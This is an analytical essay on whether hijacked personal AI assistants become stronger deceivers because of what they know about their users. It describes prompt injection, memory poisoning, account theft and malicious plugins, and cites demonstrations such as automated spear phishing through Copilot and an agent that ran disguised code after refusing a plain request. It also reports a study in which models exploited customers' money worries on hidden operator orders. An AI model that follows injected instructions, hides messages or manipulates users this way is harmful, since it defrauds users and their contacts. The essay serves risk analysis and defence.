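# Personalized persuasion by compromised assistants that know their users well

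## What personal assistants know about their users and how attackers take control

A personal assistant is an AI system that acts for one user over time, with memory and with access to accounts such as email and calendar. Like a chatbot, it answers questions, but it also searches the user's inbox, keeps track of appointments, drafts and sends messages and, in the newest products, continues tasks while the user is asleep. It does all of this better with information about the user, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have built products that collect and store that information.

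A compromised assistant is one whose outputs or actions serve an attacker while the user believes they serve the user. Whoever controls it can copy the user's mail or spend their money. The attacker can also exploit trust in the assistant and its knowledge of how the user writes, whom they know and what worries them, either to deceive the user or to deceive other people in the user's name. One view is that this knowledge makes an ordinary fraud far more dangerous, while another is that most of the danger comes from the trust and the access, and an attacker who had both would hardly need to know the user well.

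### How an assistant comes to know its user

An assistant's language model keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends. Training fixes the model's parameters, which are normally the same for every user. Any information the model uses about a particular user must be supplied again in each conversation, mostly as text, in its context. The context is everything the model can read when it answers, including the request, retrieved memories, messages and files. Memory is information about the user that the assistant stores outside the model and brings back in later conversations.

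The store of information that assistants keep about their users has grown quickly. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, traces the history for ChatGPT. In April 2024 the product began to keep "saved memories", short notes that it wrote mainly when a user asked it to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that takes notes from past conversations without being asked. The 2026 version builds a picture of the user from many chats and updates it over time, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. The result is a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. The article also reports that success at recalling facts about the user rose from 41.5 percent with the 2024 system to 82.8 percent with the newest, and success at applying the user's preferences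 rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent. The profile is therefore useful but still patchy, since the newest system failed to recall about one fact in six in the test.

In addition to chats, ChatGPT can draw on uploaded files, the user's standing instructions and content from connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Even the default model has drawn on these since May 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported. Users can also connect a growing range of increasingly intimate data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for September and October record links to iCloud mail and calendars, explanations of connected health records and, for users in the US, links to bank accounts and credit reports. All of these connections are optional, but a person who makes them gives the assistant a fair sample of their writing, a list of the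 people they deal with and much of what worries them.

Google's Gemini assistants have a similar design. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) describe a short-term memory containing the current conversation and a long-term memory that combines details the user has chosen to save with information from their files, emails and meetings.

Much of what an assistant can use is information it has inferred, which the user never set out to tell it. In one OpenAI demonstration, a user asks for help planning a few free days after a work trip to Singapore and says nothing else about themselves. The answer takes into account their taste for wildlife photography, strict need for air conditioning at night and dislike of cramped seating when dining alone. In another, a user asks what is still open for take-out, and the answer starts with the neighbourhood where they live. These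 examples are harmless and were chosen by the vendor to show off its product, but they show that a short request is enough for an assistant to draw on a user's profile.

Suppose a user asks a personal assistant what to cook on Friday. Software around the model searches the user's stored data for anything that seems relevant, such as a note that the user is vegetarian and a calendar entry about a visiting sister. It adds this material to the context, alongside the request and the developer's standing instructions, and the model reads everything as one run of text. The model may then call a tool, such as an inbox search. The results are added to the context, and the model reads it again before answering. Afterwards, a background process may turn parts of the exchange into new memories.

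OpenAI notes that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when relevant context is likely to improve the response, so the model has only a selection of that history at any one moment. An attacker who controls a single answer gets that selection plus whatever the assistant's tools can fetch on demand. If one of those tools can search the entire inbox, the data it fetches may matter more than the selection. ChatGPT can show users a list of sources below a personalized answer, but the list may leave out some of what shaped the answer, and the summary of memories that users can inspect also omits details.

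### The products in late 2026

Until recently, most people encountered these features in chatbots that responded only when prompted. In September 2026, two large companies launched agents, which are assistants that pursue a goal over many steps and can start work unprompted.

Meta came first with Muse, which its *Introducing Muse* (2026), dated 8 September, describes as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that it is for people aged 18 and over. When new users open the app, it prompts them to link personal data such as email and calendars, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Personal Agents* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts by late October, but fewer people use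 Muse regularly. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that just over 3 million people gave it at least one prompt a week some weeks after launch. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about a quarter of those who set Muse up use it daily, according to a Ukrainian report, Сизов's *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026).

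OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT. Each dot works on a separate cloud computer with a web browser, and plugins can link it to over 4,000 apps. Users can also reach their dots through the workplace chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Depending on what the user connects, a dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases. Individual subscribers at first needed a $100-a-month plan; on 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to those paying $20, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. In its announcement of that change, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises that dots "learn what matters to you". Its examples include catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and noticing a price drop on a television the user bought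 a few weeks ago. To do this, an assistant must monitor the user's bills and purchases. OpenAI does not appear to have published a user count for Dots.

Unlike both, OpenClaw runs on users' own computers. It is open-source software that people install themselves and connect to their accounts and messaging apps. It keeps its memory in ordinary text files on the same machine, so the profile's security depends on the security of the user's home computer. No single company holds the whole profile, although a firm that supplies the model over the internet still receives the context of each request. Nobody has to register to use OpenClaw, so there is no account total to compare with Muse's. According to The Korea Daily, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency recommended that OpenClaw users restrict the software's access to sensitive data, grant it only the permissions a task needs and require their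 own approval before steps such as payments.

The largest group of people at risk is probably users of ordinary chatbots, not users of agents, which get more attention. OpenAI designed ChatGPT's memory for hundreds of millions of users, and an ordinary account with memory on and Gmail connected already fits the definition of a personal assistant.

### Four routes to control

The best-known route is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the assistant reads, such as an email or web page, and the assistant follows them. It works because the model receives everything as one stream of text and has no fully reliable way to tell the user's requests from instructions in a stranger's message. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini assistants on their own accounts. The attacker sends an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document,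 and the attack begins when the user asks about their mail or their day, because the assistant then loads the hostile text into its context. For the rest of that conversation, the attacker can influence anything the assistant tells the user, and the scenarios included phishing and disinformation. The attacker sees nothing directly and can read the user's emails only by getting the assistant to send them out, which some of the scenarios also achieved. But an attacker who only wants to mislead the user may not need to read anything, since the injected instruction can leave the tailoring to the model, which already has the user's details in its context. Control normally ends with the conversation. That limit looks weaker for an agent that keeps a conversation going indefinitely, and weaker still now that ChatGPT can start an automation when something changes in a connected app, without a question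 from the user.

Memory poisoning, in which an attacker causes an assistant to store false or hostile content that affects later conversations, removes the time limit. Microsoft, describing how it protects memory in its own office assistant, points out that an attacker has to succeed in a single prompt if the assistant has no memory, but can attack in stages if it does. Its hypothetical example, modeled on patterns from real research, begins with a shared document containing hidden instructions. The assistant processes the document and nothing happens. Days later an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, the assistant writes the attacker's content into its memory, and from then on the attacker receives every change to the user's schedule. What the attacker can read or have the assistant say depends on when the assistant retrieves the poisoned entry, which may sit unused for weeks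 and then enter the context of exactly the conversation it concerns. A false fact about whom the user trusts for financial advice would also work, and it would look like any other memory in the list rather than an instruction. A poisoned entry lasts until somebody finds and removes it or a later update overwrites it. Finding one is hard with Dots because users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories", according to OpenAI, as quoted in Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Turning memory off in ChatGPT stops it from sharing memories with the dot but does not erase what the dot already holds.

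An attacker can also skip the model and steal the account or the memory files. This gives the attacker far more to read than the other routes do: years of chats, the stored profile and any connected mailbox, without having to coax a model into revealing them. Someone logged in as the user can also plant memories, change the standing instructions and send messages through whatever the account connects to. Someone who has only copied the files from a disk, as thieves have done with OpenClaw, cannot control what the victim's assistant says, but can feed the files to another model and have it write to the user or the user's friends. Control of an account lasts until the user notices and shuts the intruder out, though the intruder keeps any files already copied. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026) describe a page for reviewing and ending active sessions, but it does not manage sessions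 in third-party or connected apps. A prompt injection can also lead to the theft of an account's credentials, as in an experiment on an agent called Manus that the security firm Salt Security published on 1 October 2026 and The Korea Daily reports. The researchers sent one email to a test account that Manus could read. Manus refused a plain request to run the code inside, but ran the code when they disguised it, and the researchers obtained the credentials for the account's Gmail and Google Drive.

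The last route is through the assistant's own supply chain, where a tool, add-on or operator may be malicious. A plugin receives whatever the assistant sends it during a task and returns text that goes straight into the context. A dishonest plugin can therefore collect details one request at a time and steer answers much as an injected email would, except that the user chose to add it and it stays until they remove it. A catalogue of 4,000 apps gives users many parties to trust. The operator, meaning whoever runs the service, has more control than a plugin. Unless the design prevents it, an operator (or a rogue employee, or an intruder in its systems) can read everything and change the standing instructions behind every answer to every user, for as long as it likes, and users would have little chance of noticing. Meta seems to recognize the issue. Сизов reports plans for a version of Muse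 that would stop even Meta from viewing users' content, which suggests that the present version does not prevent Meta from doing so. Smaller firms can be in a similar position. OpenAI passes text messages between dots and their users through an outside provider, Linq, and says it has run extensive penetration tests on that arrangement.

The attacker who can read the most about a user can't always speak to them through the assistant. Someone who steals a folder of the user's data can learn about the user's life but can't change what the assistant says. Someone who injects instructions through an email can influence what the assistant says, but at first can't see the user's data. Only an attacker who hijacks the account, or a hostile operator, can reliably do both.

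### The user and the user's contacts

A compromised assistant can mislead the person who relies on it, an attack known as agent-mediated deception. The user asks a question and gets an answer that serves someone else. They have reason to trust it because they usually requested it, and it comes from an assistant they use many times a day and that has been reliable on matters such as their calendar. Product safeguards also give attackers a reason to target the user's judgment. OpenAI requires the user to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password, and says it has designed dots to ask before a payment or a booking, as Xcelcor reports. These safeguards block an attacker who wants the assistant to move money by itself, but they do much less to stop one who uses the assistant to persuade the user to move it.

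The other victims are the people the user knows. An assistant that can send email can write to a colleague or a parent in the user's name and from the user's real address. Such a message is a form of spear phishing, a fraudulent message written for one particular recipient. The recipients never chose the assistant, have no settings to check, and may not know it exists. To fool the user's sister, an attacker would want to know how the user writes and what the two of them last discussed, rather than the worries and habits that would help fool the user. Which victims an attacker can reach depends on the product. A dot that texts, for example, can text only its own user, so that channel exposes only the user, whereas a connected mailbox exposes everyone in the address book.

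### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, honestly or not. It can help the user, as when an assistant explains the fees on two savings accounts and thereby persuades them to move to the cheaper one. Manipulation is influence that exploits emotions, biases or false beliefs instead of giving good reasons. For example, an assistant whose memory records that the user lost a job last year might bring up the layoff every time they hesitate to switch accounts. Everything it says may be true, so a check for false statements would not catch it. Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief on purpose, such as by telling the user that their current bank is about to close their account when it is not.

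Persuasion, manipulation and deception overlap, because manipulation and deception are often ways of persuading. Deception has to be on purpose, so an assistant that gets a bank's opening hours wrong has made a mistake but has not deceived anyone. When an attacker controls the assistant, the purpose is the attacker's, so we can speak of deception without first settling whether a language model has intentions of its own.

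Any of these can involve much or little personalization, which means adapting a message to what the sender knows about its recipient. An honest budgeting assistant might also mention the layoff, as a reason to keep some savings within reach. But the lie about the bank requires almost no personal knowledge beyond the bank's name.

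## The case that intimate knowledge makes a hijacked assistant a powerful deceiver

A criminal who sends a million strangers a false warning that their bank account is closing knows almost nothing about them and relies on luck. Most recipients use another bank or delete the message, but a few happen to be worried about money that day. People who think intimate knowledge is what makes a hijacked assistant so dangerous argue that the attacker no longer needs luck, because the attacker can look up what one person fears and whom that person would believe about it, then wait for a day when checking would be inconvenient.

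The cybersecurity firm Hudson Rock takes this view, writing in February 2026 that malware that used to target bank logins now targets "your context". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a broader argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that an agent that gets to know someone over years, and uses that knowledge to shape all their opinions, would be "dramatically more powerful" than the propaganda people fear from TikTok. His scenario involves much stronger models than those of the time, serving a ruler who wants loyalty, and nobody hijacks them, so the argument only partly applies to crime. A thief wants far less than a ruler does, perhaps a single payment, and weaker influence might be enough to get it, but the thief may have only days to exert that influence rather than years.

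### Style, contacts, worries and timing

An attacker can pass for someone else by copying their writing style. People who know each other well notice a wrong greeting or an odd formality, and a stranger impersonating one of them has to guess at both. A sent-mail folder gives a model hundreds of samples of the user's writing to copy. The inbox is just as useful because it shows how the user's correspondents write. An attacker can then write to the user's sister as the user, or to the user as the sister.

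A hijacked assistant can use the user's contacts both as targets and as identities to impersonate. Their correspondence is more useful than an address book alone because it shows who can ask whom for what. For example, a manager can demand a report by six o'clock, and a daughter at university can ask for rent money without much explanation. The correspondence also shows where the last conversation stopped, so a false message can continue a real exchange.

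At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity and a former security architect at Microsoft, showed how little work it takes to impersonate someone once an attacker is inside their mailbox. The tool, LOLCopilot, operates Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, from an account the attacker has already taken over. According to Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot*, the tool first identifies the victim's main collaborators and collects documents and password-reset emails. For each collaborator, it then finds the latest exchange and has Copilot write a message in the victim's style, learned from the inbox.

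An intruder could have done this by hand, but it would have taken hours, and few victims would have been worth the effort. With LOLCopilot, targeting the fortieth colleague takes about as little effort as targeting the first. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’*, also stresses the gain in speed, but notes that these were proofs of concept and not evidence that hackers were widely using Copilot this way. Microsoft said it was working with Bargury on the weaknesses. Click rates from real recipients would be needed to establish whether colleagues would have believed the messages.

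An attacker who knows a user's worries can use them to push the user to act, and assistants store many such worries. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the donated ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States. ChatGPT had saved 96 percent of the entries without any detectable request from the user. Just over half of all the entries contained psychological information. Most of that concerned what people wanted, but some entries recorded what troubled them, such as loneliness or a fear of failure in career decisions. One noted that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they were short of money and could not easily reach their doctors. That entry would be especially useful to an attacker because it reveals two pressures on the user and explains why they might not get a second opinion.

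The other audit, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), covers 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal health information appeared in 21 percent of the conversations, and ChatGPT's memory tended to turn a passing symptom into a lasting trait. An attacker would therefore find a user's health worries already labelled, but some of them might be out of date. Both audits describe memory as it worked before OpenAI's redesign of June 2026.

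A stored worry helps an attacker only if the assistant's model will exploit it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested this on 15 models playing customer-service assistants in 540 everyday decisions. For each decision, they first recorded which of two options the model recommended without being told to favor either. They then gave it instructions, hidden from the customer, to steer the customer to the other option. The customer's message either disclosed a weakness ("Money is extremely tight for me right now") or stated the opposite. For example, one model had recommended a $420 airline refund over a $150 voucher in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it did so and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

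Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to do it. To measure the targeting, Jiang and colleagues took the amount by which the hidden goal raised the share of exploitative replies to customers who disclosed a weakness, and subtracted the increase for customers who said the opposite. Across the nine open-source models, the difference was 6.7 percentage points for distress and 10.4 for lack of money. It rose to 11.6 and 15.8 when the instructions offered the model points for success and told it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. The newest Gemini model reached about 20 percentage points on both without that encouragement. The models also matched the tactic to the weakness, mostly offering anxious customers relief and telling those short of money that the cost was really a saving or an investment.

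This is good evidence that many models will use a person's confided worries against them. It does not show that doing so persuades people, because the customers were invented, each got a single reply, and the researchers measured only what the assistants wrote. Some models also behaved differently. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1 percent of replies, and GPT-5.4-mini tended not to push it on customers who were short of money. The hidden instruction came from the business that ran the assistant, so the result applies most directly to a hostile operator. A model might be less likely to follow the same instruction in a stranger's email.

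A hijacked assistant can use the user's calendar to time a deception. The calendar shows when the user will be on a plane or in meetings all day, and sometimes when the one colleague who could expose a lie is on leave. It also shows which messages the user is expecting. A notice about a problem with a hotel booking looks suspicious in most weeks but ordinary two days before a trip.

### What an attacker can infer from a chat history

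Besides looking things up, an attacker can use the model to infer things the user never stated. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks an assistant to help her write to her manager to request sick leave. From that request alone, a model can plausibly guess her role at work, her relationship with the manager and something about her health.

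*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested such guesses on the chat histories of the 1,057 people in the health audit. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, most often about work, habits or state of mind. The researchers removed the messages in which people described themselves directly, then had a model guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Many of the errors followed stereotypes. The model misclassified half of the women as men, often because they asked technical questions, and placed no one over 45 in the right age bracket.

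An attacker who has the user's mailbox does not need a model to guess the user's country. Personality would be more useful to infer, since it might show which kind of appeal would work, but the results for personality are weaker. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained models on 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users to sort people into three classes on each trait. The models beat chance in several cases, especially on extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44 percent above the baseline. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the best accuracy was 61 percent and that longer histories gave better results. The researchers considered the risk to any one individual small and worried more about manipulation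 campaigns aimed at whole populations.

Earlier work on spoken interviews found even weaker results. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), the best model's estimates of how reserved people were correlated at only 0.05 with the people's own answers, which is close to guessing. Newer models may well do better. On present evidence, though, the case is strongest when it rests on plain facts in the user's files. For example, an attacker who can read that someone dreads a tax fine gains little from an estimate of how anxious they are in general.

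### What the assistant's position adds

An outside fraudster who obtained all these facts would still be a stranger sending a single message. Google DeepMind's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists "perceived authority" and "selective transparency" among the ways an assistant could exert malign influence on its user. An assistant's ordinary work gives it both, because the user is used to trusting its account of the inbox and a summary of forty emails necessarily leaves out most of their contents.

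Bargury's demonstrations included an attack of this kind that did not require a hijacked account. An attacker emails a company and presents their own bank details as those of a trusted supplier. When an employee later asks Copilot for the supplier's details, Lazzaro writes, Copilot finds the email and gives the attacker's account number. The attacker needed to know very little about the employee, which counts against the view that intimate knowledge is the main reason such deception succeeds.

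People who hold the view can reply that position and knowledge strengthen each other over time. Almost everyone ignores an ordinary phishing email, and the sender learns nothing from their silence. A user who doubts their assistant usually tells it why, and its next answer can address the doubt. An assistant can also ask questions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a chatbot built on GPT-4 estimated people's personalities about twice as well when it steered the conversation toward revealing topics as when it chatted naturally (average correlations of 0.44 and 0.22). On this argument, an attacker who controls the assistant can fill gaps in the stored profile by having it ask users about themselves.

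Controlling what the user sees may matter even more. Most frauds are fragile because a warning from the bank or a puzzled reply from the person being impersonated can expose them at any moment. If the user reads their mail through the assistant, the attacker can leave such messages out of the summary without adding anything false. The user could still find the missing message by opening the inbox, so the method works best on people who delegate the most to the assistant.

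### An invented example

Ruth designs gardens and works alone. Her assistant has access to her mailbox and calendar, and its memory records that she paid her tax late three years ago, was fined, and dreads doing it again. Her accountant, Colin, writes every year to tell her how much to pay and where. This year the payment is due on a Friday. Colin is on holiday that week, and Ruth will be on a building site all Thursday. An attacker who has taken over her account wants her to send them the tax money.

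On Wednesday evening Ruth asks what she needs to finish before the weekend. The assistant puts the tax payment first and reports that Colin has sent new account details.

The old fine gives Ruth a reason to pay at once instead of waiting for Colin to return. His name makes the new details believable, since he normally supplies them, and eleven years of his emails let the attacker write a note that sounds like him if she asks to see it. The attacker used the calendar to choose Wednesday, when the phone call she would normally make is difficult. The chat history shows that she has asked about tax forms all autumn and acted on the answers, which were correct, so the attacker can expect her to trust this one.

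Ruth hesitates anyway and says she has never known Colin to change the details so late. The attacker hears this objection, which an outsider would not have, and by morning the assistant has an explanation for it. Meanwhile, the real Colin emails the usual details from his hotel, and the assistant leaves his message out of her summary. Ruth makes the transfer from her own banking app.

The attacker could probably have managed without the old fine, because a tax deadline worries most self-employed people. But the story would have been much weaker without Colin's name, and it would have failed if Ruth had seen his email.

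### The theft of one user's OpenClaw files

Thieves have already taken files like Ruth's. In February 2026 Hudson Rock reported on a computer infected with an infostealer, malware that copies valuable files and sends them to whoever runs it. The stolen files included the working files of the user's OpenClaw assistant, among them its memory files and a file called soul.md, which sets out how the assistant should behave. Alon Gal, the firm's technology chief, told The Hacker News that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, which criminals have been able to buy ready-made since 2018.

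Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life* suggests that criminals are now "actively hunting" for such secrets, but the case itself does not establish that. The malware had no component written for OpenClaw. It collected files broadly, by type and folder name, and Hudson Rock thinks it got the assistant's memory by accident. The firm also partly inferred what the memory contained. Because soul.md told the assistant to be bold about reading and organizing the user's material, the firm thought the memory files "likely" held daily logs, private messages and calendar events. The firm's own AI system produced the account of how a thief could combine all this to take over the victim's digital identity. Hudson Rock did not report that anyone defrauded the victim or their contacts.

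Some of the other stolen files could matter more than the memory. One contained a token that would let a thief connect to the victim's assistant remotely if the computer accepted outside connections. That is plausible, because The Hacker News reports that the security company SecurityScorecard had found hundreds of thousands of OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. A thief who connected would have both the user's history and a way to speak to the user through their own assistant.

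### What must be true for the view to hold

The deception succeeds in the invented example because the author wrote it that way. For the view to hold in real cases, at least five claims must be true.

1. Attackers can both read a user's information and speak through the assistant, and can keep that control long enough to learn from the user's replies. Only a hijacked account or a hostile operator reliably gives them both powers.

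2. What the assistant knows is accurate. Stored memories do fairly well here, since Dash and colleagues found 84 percent of them directly grounded in what the user had written. Inferences are less reliable. When Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 people 215 inferences drawn from their own chats, some participants found that the model had got them wrong, and a lie built on a wrong inference may give itself away.

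3. The model will use what it knows against the user when an attacker tells it to. Most of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested did so for an operator, but the exceptions suggest that developers can train this behavior away.

4. Users and their contacts do not notice the deception or check with anyone else before the harm is done.

5. Intimate details change what people do, beyond what a competent message from the same trusted assistant would achieve without them. This is the claim that matters most. If a name, an employer and a recent purchase already provide most of the benefit, then the years of confided worries add little, and the danger lies in the assistant's position.

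## The case that personal knowledge adds little to the danger

Skeptics can consider hijacked assistants very dangerous and still doubt that the assistants' knowledge of their users adds much to the danger. They attribute the danger to the trust people place in an assistant and the accounts it can use.

The two sides disagree about the size of one quantity:

*added harm = people reached × loss per success × (success rate with personal knowledge − success rate without it)*

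The fair way to measure what personal knowledge adds is to compare two attackers who control the same assistant and write equally well, when only one of them has read the user's files. A tailored message from a hijacked assistant will almost certainly beat a mass email from a stranger, but that comparison also includes the advantage of the assistant's position. Skeptics give three separate arguments that the gap between the first two attackers' success rates is small.

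### Most people respond to the same messages

Tailoring a message helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose an attacker can appeal either to fear or to thrift. If fear works better on everyone, the attacker can use it on everyone, and knowing each person's character doesn't improve the choice. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that fear succeeds with 10 percent of one half of the population and 4 percent of the other half, and thrift does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message then succeeds with 7 percent of people, while sending each person the right one succeeds with 10 percent. The three-point gain exists only because the two halves differ so sharply.

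Political scientists have found that people seldom differ like that. Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, uses many randomized experiments to argue that a persuasive message moves very different kinds of people in the same direction and by "about the same amount". An argument for immigration, for example, slightly raises support among opponents and supporters alike. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, a review of persuasion research, found that the choice between two message designs typically had an effect of about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The typical effect was no larger when researchers specified the conditions in which a design ought to work best.

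Experiments with AI mostly suggest that personal knowledge adds little to persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), giving models a person's opinions and a few facts such as age and party added 0.43 percentage points to their persuasive effect on average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a general instruction to supply information was enough for AI to out-persuade champion debaters.

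People who fear intimate knowledge can answer that "about the same amount" is a loose standard, and that knowledge can help a thief choose victims even when it doesn't make the message more persuasive. In one of Coppock's experiments, an article in favor of a flat tax moved Republicans by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats by 0.54. Those results are alike to a political scientist who wants to know whether the two parties react in opposite directions, but a thief would see that Republicans were about twice as easy to move and write only to them.

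Coppock also excludes messages about which groups support a policy, because these can push people in opposite directions. Many frauds are more like those messages than like arguments. In the invented example of Ruth, the garden designer, the assistant told her that her accountant Colin had sent new account details. The only reason it gave her to believe them was that they came from Colin, whose name would have meant nothing to anyone else. Research on arguments about tax and immigration therefore provides little evidence about the effect of knowing who her accountant was, which mattered most in her case.

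Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no benefit when GPT-4 tailored messages to demographic and political facts, and offered three explanations. The best argument for a policy may be the same whoever is listening. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what each group believes, or reduced each group to its most common opinion and so written stereotypes. Better models, or a fuller record of the individual, could fix the last two problems, but if the first explanation is right, tailoring would still add little.

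### Teeny and Matz on the traits people care about

The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz responded to that experiment with a theoretical objection. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) summarizes their argument as saying that tailoring to a trait should not work on someone to whom that trait doesn't matter. A woman of 52 who never thinks about her age has no reason to be persuaded by a message for people in their fifties, but she might respond to one about her fear of depending on her children. Teeny and Matz therefore expect tailoring to personality and moral values to work better than tailoring to demographics. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported that personalized ChatGPT messages were more influential than non-personalized ones.

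Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, called the objection "puzzling", since age, race and party have long shaped political attitudes. They added that campaigns can obtain such facts but not psychological traits. That is a good answer for campaigns, but not for a hijacked assistant. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT's memories often contain psychological information, and Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) reports Teeny's view that chat histories reveal people's private thoughts. An attacker with those histories has the kind of data that most of the disappointing experiments lacked. Hackenburg and Margetts grant that tailoring may need richer data than many people expected.

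This allows for the view that intimate knowledge is dangerous but gives little evidence for it. The objection could also become impossible to test, because if tailoring fails, someone can always say that the researchers picked a trait the person didn't care about. A fair test would have to establish what each participant cares about before anyone writes a message. Teeny also warns that too much personalization can backfire when it feels invasive, and an assistant that brings up a private fear just when it helps its case might well have that effect.

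### An assistant with enough access can act by itself

Skeptics also argue that an attacker who wants a user's tax documents doesn't need to persuade the user to hand them over if the assistant can send them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists forwarding a sensitive email, sending money and deleting files among the actions a hijacked browser agent could in theory take. It also describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

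Persuasion matters only where the attack still needs a person to do something, such as approve an action, type a password, make a bank transfer or believe a falsehood. Even then it may not matter much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. In a study Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one request replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent caught it. The share was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

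If 86 percent of people approve a dangerous action for an attacker who knows nothing about them, as in that test, personal knowledge can add at most 14 percentage points. However, the testers had nothing at stake, and Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing approval requests with automated checks. Its users also rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented, so people do look harder at some decisions. They would probably pay more attention to a request to move their savings than to the fiftieth command they were asked to approve that afternoon.

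The usual reply is that developers are closing off the attacks that need no persuasion. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that potentially dangerous actions should not happen "silently or without appropriate safeguards". When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, a safeguard is meant to detect this and either ask the user first or block the transmission. As noted earlier, OpenAI also makes the user take over for money transfers. The better such controls work, the more often an attacker has to persuade the user, especially for the largest thefts.

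Not all developers are moving toward more human approval, however. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automated checks would replace approval of each action by default in most Claude apps. An attacker then has to fool software, and knowing the user's fears doesn't help with that. Knowing the user's habits might still help, because the check assesses whether an action fits what the user wanted, and a theft that looked like a routine payment could be harder to detect.

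The argument about access does not apply when the attacker wants to change what a user believes. The attacker has to persuade the user to distrust a colleague or change their vote, because no tool can make them do so.

### Public facts may be enough

A convincing lure needs a name, a believable sender and a reason to act soon. For many working people, all of these are public. An employer's website may name a person's manager, and a professional profile gives their job history. Ruth's website would show what she does and how to reach her, and she has the same tax deadline as everyone else. An attacker could write to her about a late payment without reading any of her private messages.

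If that is right, the formula's success rate "without personal knowledge" should be raised to the rate an attacker achieves with public facts, and private files should count only for what they add to it. Each new fact probably adds less than the last. Learning which bank someone uses turns a useless message into a plausible one, but learning a ninth thing that worries them may change nothing. If public facts are enough, hiding private ones from the assistant also won't protect its user much.

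The other side can point out that some people have far more public information about them than others. A sales manager may have most of a career online, while a retired father may have almost nothing. Public sources also rarely reveal enough of a private conversation for a fraudster to continue it. Prominent people and their staff presumably see many lures built from public facts and have learned to distrust them. Private details could get such a target to answer a message that a secretary would otherwise delete. Both positions are plausible, and only a comparison of real lures can show how much private knowledge adds to public facts.

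### A small gain against many people or one

The table applies the formula to two attacks, and all its numbers are invented. In the mass attack, a dishonest plugin shows 100,000 users a false $50 renewal fee. In the other, an attacker controls one wealthy person's assistant and wants a $5 million transfer.

| | Mass attack | One wealthy target |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 100,000 | 1 |
| Loss per success | $50 | $5,000,000 |
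| Success rate without personal knowledge | 2% | 2% |
| Success rate with personal knowledge | 3% | 3% |
| Added harm | $50,000 | $50,000 |
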